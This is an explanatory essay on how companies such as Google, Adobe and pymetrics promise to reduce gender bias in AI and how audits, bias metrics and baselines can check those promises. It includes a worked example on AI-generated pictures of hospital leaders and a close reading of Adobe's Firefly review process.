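# Corporate promises on gender bias in AI and whether independent audits support them

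## Company promises about gender bias and the ways they can be checked

Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that they test their products for unfair bias, including gender bias, and work to reduce it. Google and Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, both make such promises. These promises usually belong to an ethical AI programme, meaning a company's published principles and the staff, reviews and tests meant to apply them. Gender bias here means a systematic difference in how an AI system depicts, describes or treats people according to gender, judged against a stated standard, which is needed to tell bias from mere difference.

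Skewed depiction is the easiest kind of gender bias to see. Someone asks an image generator for a doctor a hundred times over, and nearly every picture shows a man. (Whether the pictures ought to show an equal split or the real share of women among doctors is a question of baseline, and the answer can change the verdict.)

Unequal error rates are hard to spot from one person's experience. A woman whose phone repeatedly fails to recognise her face will probably blame the lighting, and only a comparison across many faces can show that the system fails more often for women. The Gender Shades study found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition tools, including those made by IBM and Microsoft, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

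An AI system can also make unequal decisions about jobs, loans or care, for example by denying women credit more often than men with the same finances. In 2018 the public learned that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022).

### Why companies began to publish principles

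Corporate AI principles date mostly from the second half of the 2010s, when public opinion turned against the large technology companies. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, traces this "techlash" to a run of scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Evidence of gender bias added to the pressure. *Real or artificial?*, a 2019 Associated Press report, listed racial and gender bias in facial recognition among the worries that companies were trying to calm with their new ethics campaigns.

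Companies responded by publishing AI principles. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used a broader count and found 117 documents published between 2015 and 2020. Private companies issued more of them than any other type of organisation, and 2018 was the peak year for technology companies. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) cites a survey of prominent principles in which every document mentioned fairness and non-discrimination, while only 69% mentioned human control of technology.

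Companies then set up ethics teams and advisory boards, with mixed results. Google announced a council of outside advisers in March 2019 and dissolved it a little more than a week later, after thousands of employees demanded the removal of one member. The researcher Ben Wagner told the Associated Press that much of this activity was "ethics-washing", a show put on to avoid regulation. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered the campaigns a positive step overall but said their worth would depend on how they were implemented.

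Companies also had a commercial motive, since Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft had both warned investors that products seen as unethical could damage their reputations and finances. But that does not make their promises false. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes ethics-washing as "decoupling", a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. On that account, publishing principles is neither good nor bad in itself, and an outsider could test a charge of ethics-washing if the company's promises are specific enough to compare with its conduct.

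### Principles, process claims and outcome claims

Much of what companies publish about gender bias is too vague to check. A principle such as "We avoid unfair bias" cannot be proved false, because the company has not stated which differences it counts as unfair. If a critic shows that nine in ten doctors drawn by an image generator are men, the company can reply that the pictures reflect the profession or the training data, or that the difference is too small to matter. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the point in Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments* that two people can both endorse fairness and hold almost opposite views of what it requires.

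"We review every product for gender bias before launch" is a process claim, a statement that the company follows a procedure. A single product that reached customers without a review would prove it false. Outsiders would find this hard to check because, although launch dates are public, the review records, test logs and staff who remember what happened are inside the company.

An outcome claim is a statement about what the product does, such as "When a user asks for a picture of a doctor, our generator shows a woman 45 to 55 per cent of the time." Anyone with an account can test this. If a tester requests 1,000 pictures and 280 show women, the claim is false for that prompt and that version of the product, even if the company followed its procedures conscientiously. Chance alone would almost never produce a count that low.

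Some promises cover both a company's process and its outcomes. Pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants by having them play online games, told employers that it tested each of its models for bias before use and retrained any that failed. Its test came from US employment guidelines. The tester divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a result below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") is a warning sign. If 50% of men and 38% of women pass, this impact ratio is 0.76 and the model fails. Checking whether pymetrics ran the test requires different evidence from checking whether results for real applicants stayed within the limit.

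### Who checks, and on whose terms

The word "audit" is a poor guide to what kind of check took place. Specialists sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, but they define the categories differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues class work by paid contractors as second-party and keep "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the company. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply "third-party" to ostensibly independent bodies engaged to do the audit, and observe that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. A consultancy hired by a company can thus be second-party in one paper and third-party in the other, although Deborah Raji is an author of both. It is safer to ask who picks the tests, who pays, who sees inside the system and who may publish.

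| Kind of check | Who picks the tests | Who pays | Who sees inside | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal review**: by the company's own staff | The company | The company | Staff | The company |
| **Commissioned audit**: by an outside firm that the company chooses and pays | The company and the firm, by contract | The company | The firm, as far as the contract allows | Whoever the contract names |
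| **Independent audit**: by a body whose tests, conclusions and right to publish the company does not control | The auditor | Preferably a regulator, a common fund or another third party | The auditor, under agreed or legally enforceable access | The auditor |
| **Outside test**: by researchers or journalists who use the product as any customer can | The testers | The testers or their funders | Nobody outside the company | The testers |
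| **Certification**: by a body that checks the company against a published standard | The standard and the certifier | The company | The certifier, mostly through records and interviews | The company displays the certificate; the full report usually stays private |
| **Regulatory oversight**: by a public authority | The authority, within its legal powers | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The authority, where the law gives it access | The authority, within confidentiality rules |

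Internal reviewers usually see the most and are best placed to get a fault fixed, but they seldom publish their findings. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Amazon did not announce what it had found in its hiring tool, and a Reuters reporter broke the story years later.

Commissioned audits vary in how thorough they are. HireVue, which sells interview software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the assessment's documentation and interviewed staff and other interested people, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models itself. HireVue then quoted the audit in a press release as showing that its predictions "work as advertised". VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* noted that readers had to sign a legal agreement before seeing the eight-page report. HireVue told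 The Markup that it had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for the narrow focus.

Pymetrics gave its auditors, a team at Northeastern University, much more freedom. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report that they received source code, documentation and representative data, and took payment up front as a grant. They also report that they did not disclose their tests in advance and kept the right to publish all their findings except proprietary material. However, they set out to test the company's own claim about its compliance with the four-fifths rule. Raji and colleagues argue that letting the company help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. This seems a fair criticism of the audit's scope, but it gives no reason to doubt the answers to the questions the team did ask.

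The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For 233 of the 473 plants in the trial, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment shows that a formally separate auditor can mislead the public when the audited firm pays for the audit. It cannot isolate the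 effect of payment, because the new system also included surprise re-measurement of some readings. Factory emissions are also simpler to measure than bias in a language model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the company and has enforceable rights of access. They write that most third-party algorithmic audits today are at grade 2.

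Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need. How much access matters depends on the product. Anyone can count the women in a set of generated pictures, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how the hiring software scored the other applicants. Outsiders who test a system also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists among the obstacles to this work.

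Certification is well suited to checking companies' claims about their processes. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, means that a certifier has found the required procedures in place. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets impartiality rules for certifiers.

Public authorities can have the strongest powers and still run the wrong test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government measurement agency, tested facial recognition software regularly for years without comparing results across demographic groups. Raji and colleagues count this as an audit failure. The agency began comparing them only after outsiders had published Gender Shades, and it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

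### When a good auditor confirms that a review board exists

Suppose a company announces that an ethics board reviews its AI products, and pays a respected outside firm to check. The firm interviews the members, reads the minutes and reports that the board exists and meets every month. Even if the firm is competent and honest, its report doesn't show whether the board's reviews reduce gender bias in the products.

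An audit firm that confirms a company's review board has members and has met recently has some evidence about the company's process, because the check could have failed. The firm could have found an empty membership list or a board that last met two years ago. But a board can meet every month and still miss half the products, so to verify a claim such as "our board reviews every launch," the firm would also need to check the company's launches against the board's minutes.

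The public has learned nothing about outcomes. The firm looked at no pictures, so it would have written the same report whether the company's image generator showed women in 50% of its pictures of doctors or in 5%. To conclude anything about the pictures from a report on the board, a reader has to assume that the board finds bias and can stop a launch, and the firm tested neither assumption. Green gives a reason to doubt the second, writing that corporate ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects. A more eminent or unpaid auditor would not solve this problem, because independence would only make the findings about the board's meetings more believable.

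A company can build the bias test it promised and still produce adverse impact in some jobs, as pymetrics shows. Wilson and colleagues tried to trick the company's software into approving a biased model and failed, because every route through the code led to the bias test. They confirmed that the company had faithfully built the process it described, and concluded that the process produced models within the four-fifths rule for gender and race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no power to edit or veto the research. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when positions were examined separately,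 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give an analogy from gender in which software recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, yet the overall rates for men and women could match perfectly. Their measurements cover race, so they don't show how the pymetrics models treated women. They do show that a company can run the bias test it promised, satisfy a careful auditor that it does so, and still produce outcomes that fail the same rule when counted job by job.

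## How gender bias is measured and what it is measured against

Anyone who measures gender bias has to decide what to count, how to group the results and which baseline to use. For example, whether pymetrics' software passed the four-fifths rule depended on whether researchers pooled results across jobs.

### Four measures

For image generators, the usual measure is the share of women in the outputs:

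Share of women = pictures showing a woman ÷ pictures showing a person

If 28 of 100 pictures of a doctor show a woman, the share is 28%. Whether that counts as bias depends on the baseline. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use two baselines to test the Stable Diffusion image generators. Their distance from parity is the percentage of men minus 50, ignoring the sign, so these pictures score 22. Their gap from the workforce is the percentage of women in the pictures minus the percentage of women in the job. If 38% of real doctors were women, the gap would be −10 points. Chance also affects the measured share. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n pictures is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 9.8 points either way when the split is even and n is 100.

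The gap in error rates suits systems that can be right or wrong about a person, such as face recognition:

Error gap = (errors on women ÷ women tested) − (errors on men ÷ men tested)

A phone that fails to recognise 60 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men has error rates of 6% and 2%, a gap of 4 percentage points. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies a software package for testing AI systems, classes this as a quality-of-service harm, meaning that the product works less well for some people than for others. The type of error also matters, and RStudio's *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (2021) lists separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Suppose a lender's software makes 10 mistakes per 100 applicants of each gender. If most of the mistakes about women are wrongful refusals and most of the mistakes about men are wrongful approvals, women are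 worse off even though the overall error rates are equal. To calculate any of these rates, a tester has to know the right answer. It is easy to check whose face a phone was shown, but hard to find out whether a job applicant whom nobody hired would have done the job well.

A swap test changes only the gender in the input and records what happens to the output:

Swap effect = rate of favourable results with a woman's name − rate with a man's name, for the same inputs

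A tester might submit 200 CVs twice, once under men's names and once under women's. If the software recommends 90 of the "men" and 80 of the "women", the recommendation rate falls from 45% to 40%, an effect of −5 percentage points. That average can hide changes in both directions. If 20 CVs lost their recommendation under a woman's name and 10 gained one, the name changed the result for 15% of the CVs. Google's *Fairness*, a page for software developers, calls the idea behind such tests counterfactual fairness and warns that it may miss broader biases across groups. For example, software that marks down career breaks would treat both copies of a CV alike and pass, even if female applicants are more likely than male applicants to have taken a break.

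The impact ratio, which pymetrics used to test its models, compares selection rates. When men are the group selected more often, it is:

Impact ratio = (women selected ÷ women who applied) ÷ (men selected ÷ men who applied)

The impact ratio does not account for qualifications. It approximates demographic parity, which, according to Google's glossary for developers, requires equal selection rates even if one group is more qualified on average. Software can therefore have no error gap and still fall below the customary ratio of 0.8. If 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women meet a job's stated requirement, and the software picks exactly those 70 people, it has made no mistakes, but its impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Neither measure shows whether the job really needs that requirement, so someone has to judge that separately.

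In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the guidelines behind the 0.8 threshold, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the EEOC planned to rescind them, though the anti-discrimination statute would stay in force.

### Rival baselines for pictures

Error gaps, swap tests and impact ratios compare women with men directly, so equal treatment has an obvious value, either zero or one. The share of women in a set of pictures has no such reference point. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) describes three possible policies. If a user asked for ten pictures of chief executives, a generator that copied the largest US companies would show one woman, one that aimed for an equal split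 would show five, and one that deliberately over-represented women might show ten.

The case for an equal split is strongest where no statistics exist. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, most of which have no gender statistics to compare the images with. The moral argument for parity is that pictures of a job may influence who can imagine doing it, so a generator that copies a workforce shaped by past exclusion could help preserve that exclusion. But an equal split would underrepresent women relative to the actual workforce in some jobs, such as registered nursing in the US, where about 87% of workers are women according to the official figures that Gupta and Brown use.

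An equal split also needs a tolerance, since no generator will hit 50% every time. *INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image generators, allows each group to miss its expected share by up to a fifth of that share. For two genders, a result from 40% to 60% women would pass.

Supporters of the workforce baseline argue that pictures of a profession should reflect the makeup of its workforce. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out that people often assume generic AI pictures of clinicians are based on reality, so a set of pictures can mislead by overstating diversity as well as by understating it.

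It is difficult to decide which workforce a generator's output should match. Gupta and Brown found that the prompt "cleaner" could refer to US janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, or to maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution. The choice did not affect their conclusion because the generators showed only 8% to 20% women, which is below even the figure for janitors. A generator that showed 59% women would be harder to judge because its figure would be 30 points too high for janitors and 30 points too low for maids.

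Measured bias also depends on which region's labour figures are used as the baseline. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, scored each generator on whether it exaggerated the gender imbalance in real jobs. One version of Google's Imagen exaggerated it by 0.6% against US figures and reduced it by 2% against global ones. Both numbers are too close to zero to mean much, but a company could quote the global one to claim that its product "reduces stereotypes".

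Deliberate over-representation of the minority has fewer defenders in this literature. Richter and colleagues cite an argument that temporarily showing more of an under-represented group, in advertisements for example, can draw attention to discrimination. A hospital trying to recruit women as surgeons might reasonably want most of the surgeons on its posters to be women. However, this baseline is hard to test against because it doesn't specify how much over-representation is enough. It can also misrepresent established facts, as when Google's Gemini produced ethnically diverse pictures of German soldiers in the Second World War.

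Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the right baseline depends on what the picture is for. The choice affects how biased a generator appears. In their results, Adobe's Firefly drew 54% of ophthalmologists as men, which is close to an equal split but well below the real figure of 71% to 73% in North America. Some technical papers leave the choice to others. *FairGen* (2025), which presents a method for steering a generator towards any chosen mix of people, treats the definition of a fair mix as outside its scope.

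Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, offer a more useful answer, although they tested it mainly on skin tone. They ask whoever runs the generator to declare a target in advance, and then measure how far the pictures are from that target. This stops a company from running the test first and then choosing a baseline that makes the result look good. It doesn't settle which target is right, and they accept that a user could declare a biased one.

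### What users say they want

Developers and researchers have argued about these baselines largely without asking the people who use the products. Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 people in the US, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the real share of men or women among chief executives, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners" (evidently meaning kindergarten teachers). The survey also included nine unrelated questions, such as how many people in ten suffer from depression, to disguise its purpose.

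The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one category, about 120 per category, and showed them 11 AI-generated images. Each image showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from none to ten. Participants chose the image they thought appropriate.

Across all categories, 26% of participants chose exactly the gender split they had earlier estimated. Only 5% chose an equal split when they believed the real one was unequal, and 12% chose an image in which the usual minority outnumbered the usual majority. Another 14% wanted to see only the dominant gender, although they knew the other was present in reality. Most of the remaining answers were close to the participant's own estimate, and by the study's figures roughly six in ten participants chose an image within one person of theirs. Men and women answered alike, as did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist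 attitudes.

Idealism may partly explain the average preferences. Participants thought that 80% of chief executives were men, but on average they wanted the share of men in the images to be about 14 percentage points lower. For nurses, they also wanted a split closer to equal than the one they believed existed. I don't take the 12% as strong evidence of support for affirmative action, because the figure was about as high for terrorists as for nurses.

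The study has limits as evidence for the workforce baseline. Asking people for real proportions first may have put statistics in their minds, despite the disguise. Participants' preferences also reflected reality as they imagined it. They estimated that 24% of nurses were men, while the US figure in Gupta and Brown is 13%. They wanted the images to lean towards an equal split, with men making up roughly a third of the nurses, so a generator that satisfied them would show more than twice the real share. Richter and colleagues say that user preferences cannot settle what is ethically right, and they ask designers who depart from those preferences to explain their reasons openly.

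### A worked example: pictures of hospital leaders

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2025) compared the gender mix in AI-generated pictures of US hospital leaders with published data from 4,397 US hospitals. In October 2024, the researchers asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.0 and Google's Imagen 3, all since superseded, for "a photo of the face of" four kinds of leader. Each generator produced 100 pictures per role, for a total of 1,200 across the three. Two reviewers independently recorded the gender they saw in each picture.

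| Percentage of men | US hospitals | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Imagen 3 | 95% interval for Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73.2 | 100 | 96 | 68 | 59 to 77 |
| Chief financial officer | 65.2 | 100 | 84 | 42 | 32 to 52 |
| Chief medical officer | 85.7 | 100 | 91 | 53 | 43 to 63 |
| Chief nursing officer | 9.4 | 46 | 7 | 38 | 28 to 48 |
| All four roles | 60.6 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 45 to 55 |

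(The hospital total of 60.6% follows from the paper's own counts, 8,629 men in 14,246 posts. The paper prints 60.1%.)

Imagen's 100 pictures of chief executives showed 68% men and 32% women. With p = 0.32 and n = 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 41% women. That interval includes the workforce baseline of 26.8% but excludes an equal split. Consistency with the baseline is a modest finding, because a generator whose long-run share of women was 25% or 40% could easily have produced the same count.

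The result is the opposite for Imagen's finance chiefs, of whom 42% were men. That share is compatible with an equal split but far from the real 65.2%. The nursing chiefs match neither benchmark, since 38% is too few men for an equal split and about four times the real share of 9.4%.

Across all 400 pictures, Imagen showed 50.3% men, which a company could truthfully advertise as near-perfect balance. The total was nearly even because a surplus of men among chief executives, and a slight one among medical chiefs, offset a surplus of women among finance and nursing chiefs. Compared with real hospitals, Imagen showed too few men in three roles and too many in the fourth, with an average error of about 22 percentage points per role.

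An even overall split between men and women can also hide outright stereotyping. Contreras tested the later Imagen 4 on 75 prompts, 25 each for jobs that are typically male, typically female and neither. The pictures showed men 52% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for typically male jobs and 16% for typically female ones. Imagen 3's overall figure was less than two points different, even though that model had understated a real gender difference between hospital roles.

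### What the counts leave out

A person in a generated picture has no gender identity, so raters can only record the gender they perceive. Gandhi and colleagues argue that perceived gender is the right thing to measure, because a picture affects viewers through what they see in it. Human raters also agree almost perfectly. The two reviewers of the hospital pictures disagreed about gender once in 1,200 cases.

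Larger studies use software to rate pictures, which introduces its own errors. Gupta and Brown classified 8,000 pictures with DeepFace, a program trained mainly on photographs of real people. One of them checked 50 of its labels by eye and agreed with 48. Random mistakes at that rate would hardly affect a finding of 90% men, but mistakes in one direction could matter when a result is close to the baseline. If a program labelled one woman in ten as a man and made no other errors, a set with equal numbers of men and women would appear to be 55% men.

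Most studies sort people into only two categories, so they can't show how a generator treats non-binary people. Adding a third category changes little if the generator never draws anyone who would fit it. The hospital reviewers could choose "other" but did so for only one picture. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found no androgynous figures in 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six generators. That absence makes it easier to count men and women, but it could itself be a form of bias.

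The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. Vandewiele and colleagues asked six image generators for "a portrait" of each kind of worker, with and without a single added adjective, and generated 100 pictures for every combination. HiDream drew 72% of hospital directors as men with no adjective, but 15% when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait. FLUX drew 5% of surgeons as men in "beautiful" portraits and 67% in "corporate" ones. Nurses were women in every picture from all six generators, with or without an adjective.

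Gupta and Brown recommend testing at least three to five phrasings for each job. They used five, with 20 pictures for each phrasing, and report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were more sensitive to wording. The evidence for that trend is weaker than the evidence for the swings in the hospital portraits, because with only 20 pictures, chance alone can produce a spread of about 11 percentage points when the true split is even.

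## What Adobe says it does about gender bias

Adobe promises to look for gender bias in its AI products and reduce it, and describes its procedure in some detail. It has not said publicly what mix of men and women its Firefly image generator should draw or actually draws. Most of its statements are therefore about its process, and outsiders can check only some of them.

### The promise and its qualifications

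Adobe bases its ethical AI programme on three principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency. *Our Commitment to AI Ethics*, updated in October 2024, defines accountability as taking ownership of what Adobe's AI tools do, responsibility as assessing how they affect people, and transparency as "reasonable public disclosure" of how the company develops and uses AI.

Adobe's current principles page covers bias under responsibility. It says Adobe "seeks to mitigate bias related to human attributes" and lists gender among a dozen examples, with race, age, disability and income. By writing "seeks to", Adobe promises only to try, so it could keep the promise even if Firefly drew every doctor as a man.

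In the 2024 document, Adobe makes a stronger promise to correct harmful bias in its systems' output "regardless of the input". This is the closest Adobe comes to promising an outcome, and it rules out the common excuse that a product only reflects its training data. But Adobe does not define "harmful", so no count of pictures could prove that it had broken this promise.

Adobe also writes that fairness does not mean treating all customers uniformly, and gives demographic marketing as an example. That is reasonable for a company that sells marketing software, since few people would object to a shop advertising maternity clothes mainly to women. Adobe considers targeting acceptable if it fits "the norms and values of our society", but these differ between the countries where it has customers. The company gives priority to fairness in employment, housing, credit and health information, where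 mistakes can do the most damage. Those areas don't cover gender-skewed pictures of surgeons or chief executives, the most obvious gender risk in an image generator.

Adobe commits to measuring harm in both versions of its principles. The 2024 version referred to documenting "the prevalence of harm", while the current wording is "when harm occurs". Prevalence is a rate, such as the percentage of pictures that follow a stereotype, so the 2024 wording implies that Adobe collects such figures. Adobe does not promise to publish them in either version.

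### From impact assessment to launch

Adobe's *GenAI Built for Business* (2024), a brief for corporate customers, gives the fullest account of the company's internal process. A product team that wants to build an AI feature first submits an assessment of what business problem the feature addresses and whether it could reinforce stereotypes or produce other unintended results. The team goes ahead if the risk appears low, but works with Adobe's ethics staff throughout development if it appears high. They may add training data, build filters, change the algorithm or retrain the model, repeating this until the feature meets Adobe's principles. When a feature runs on another company's model, Adobe may add its own filters for prompts and results.

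Testers then look for amplified stereotypes, harmful content and ways of abusing the system. Adobe's *Taking an ethical approach to artificial intelligence*, an older web page, mentions automated tests and human evaluation. After testing, the feature may go to the AI Ethics Review Board, whose members are Adobe employees. Business customers usually get a private trial of the feature before Adobe opens it to the public.

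| Step | How firmly Adobe commits to it |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment by the product team | Required for every AI feature |
| Joint work with the ethics team | Required if the assessment indicates a high risk |
| Automated and human testing for bias | Standard practice, with no stated minimum or pass mark |
| Final review by the AI Ethics Review Board | Discretionary in the 2024 brief, compulsory in some other statements |
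| Private trial, then public trial | Usual, but not guaranteed |
| Reports from users | Always open in Firefly, where "biased" is one of the reasons a user can tick; Adobe decides how to respond |

Adobe has given conflicting accounts of the Board's role. According to the 2024 brief, the Board "may conduct a final review", while the older web page says it reviews only the features with the highest potential ethical impact. *Building responsible generative AI solutions for the new creative era* (2024), a one-page Adobe graphic, uses "may" in one panel but says in another that the Board "reviews features before release". In an undated German datasheet on Firefly, Adobe promises a strict review of all AI features before release. Jennifer Mulveny, who directs government relations for Adobe in Asia Pacific, said in February 2026 that "every new AI tool must go through our AI Ethics Review Board",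 according to Business Today (2026).

These statements might be compatible if "go through" includes the Board's part in the first assessment, since the 2024 brief says the Board decides which features are high-risk. But a customer could easily take Mulveny to mean that the Board examines every finished product, and the brief makes that check optional. An auditor would need to know which version Adobe stands by, because no launch record could contradict a statement that the Board "may" examine a product.

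Some evidence suggests that the process can stop a product. In the talk *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, Li (2024), who manages an engineering team that evaluates Firefly, described a "go/no-go decision" by an interdisciplinary team. Before that decision, the ethics committee reviews test results on nudity, violence, hateful content and the misrepresentation of ethnicity and identity. This partly answers Green's criticism that corporate ethics boards lack the power to veto projects. Li's slides do not include an example of a "no-go" or the level of bias that would cause one.

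The people and committees behind the process still appear to be in place. Grace Yee, a senior director at Adobe, told Tech Brew (2024) that she drives the company's AI ethics governance. She was still overseeing the ethics committee and board in February 2026, according to her biography for an Adobe webinar.

### How Adobe works on bias in Firefly

Adobe admits that Firefly had a problem with stereotypes at first. In *Building with everyone is just building better*, Adobe's Product Equity team, which works on making products usable by people of every identity, recalls that prompts such as "CEO" and "doctor" frequently produced "a limited set of identities". The team heard about this from users after launch, so the stereotypes had reached the public despite Adobe's testing, although the user reports then served their stated purpose.

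One remedy is to change the training data. Li described using human and automated moderation to remove harmful images and acquiring new ones to fill gaps. Adobe's 2024 brief gives an example unrelated to bias: early versions of Firefly drew hands with more than five fingers, and the team concluded that it needed more pictures of hands. Adobe could deal with a shortage of female surgeons in the same way, but it would first have to decide how many there should be, which is more open to dispute than the number of fingers on a hand.

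Adobe also tests Firefly with prompts chosen to provoke bad results. According to *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, testers record how often the output could harm marginalised groups and compare the pictures produced for different social identities. In the most detailed example, which involves gender expression, users complained on social media that the term "drag queen" did not reliably produce pictures. Adobe recognised that a filter meant to prevent offence could exclude a group of people. It wrote test prompts about gender identity, used them to train the model, and reports that the pictures became more varied and less stereotyped.

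As a third method, Firefly can add details to prompts that do not specify what a person looks like, so that the pictures vary. Adobe's article describes this for race and skin tone. Staff assign values to how these are distributed in each region, and a prompt such as "woman" then gives results that suit the user's location.

Alexandru Costin, then Adobe's head of generative AI, said on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that the method also covers gender. According to a TubeGraph summary of the episode, *VP of Generative AI at Adobe Alexandru Costin*, one model detects references to people, including job titles such as "lawyer". The system then introduces the "correct distribution" of skin tones, genders and age groups for the country the request came from. If the correct share of women among lawyers in a country were 45%, about 45 of every 100 pictures of lawyers requested there would be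 meant to show a woman.

The summary may not quote Costin exactly, but if it is broadly right, Adobe has had to choose gender targets, because a system cannot introduce a distribution nobody has specified. It is unclear from the summary whether a "correct" distribution would match a country's lawyers, match its whole population or be an equal split. As the hospital pictures showed, that choice can decide whether a generator passes or fails.

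Adjustment by region also complicates outside testing. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, itsf999 (2025), a user in Europe, complained about the ethnicity of the people in Firefly's pictures. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly uses a customer's location to show people of similar ethnicity, but did not mention gender. If gender targets also vary by country, testers in Berlin and Delhi could correctly report different shares of women from the same prompt.

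The adjustment can produce stereotypes of its own. In the forum thread *Regional bias in images* (2024), started by gino349578368ax4, a customer in Switzerland reported asking for stand-up comedians and getting people dressed as cowherds. Customers in Japan and Peru complained of historical or traditional costume. These anecdotes come only from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how common the fault was, but they show why a company should test a bias correction as carefully as it tests for the original bias.

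### The figures Adobe has published

Adobe's published figures on this work mostly measure effort. *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* reports that its teams assessed over 3,700 pieces of feedback, 25,000 prompts and 50,000 images. The later Product Equity article puts the total at more than 200,000 images and prompts. It concludes that Firefly "now delivers more accurate, inclusive, and inspiring creative outputs", but gives no measurements from before or after the changes.

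A large number of checked images is compatible with any result, but it does suggest that Adobe could report gender shares if it wanted to. At 100 pictures per job, 50,000 pictures would be enough to estimate the share of women in 500 jobs, each to within about 10 percentage points. (Adobe's reviewers were looking for many kinds of harm, so they may not have sorted the pictures this way.)

Li's talk is the closest Adobe has come to publishing a gender result. In the slides, Li compares two image models on the diversity of gender, skin colour and age in the people they draw, but labels the models only "A" and "B" and gives no target or baseline for gender. Customers therefore cannot tell whether they have used either model, or whether Adobe considered the results acceptable. Still, the comparison indicates that by 2024 Adobe was measuring gender diversity and could compare one model with another.

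Adobe does not appear to have published a gender distribution, a target distribution, or an error rate by gender for any named version of Firefly. It comes closest to a target in its articles on Firefly, where it calls for "discoverable representation" and defines this as being able to see diversity in "a reasonable percentage of outputs". Adobe gives no number, so a reasonable percentage might mean one woman in ten pictures, or five in ten. The figure for Firefly's ophthalmologists came from Gandhi and colleagues, not Adobe.

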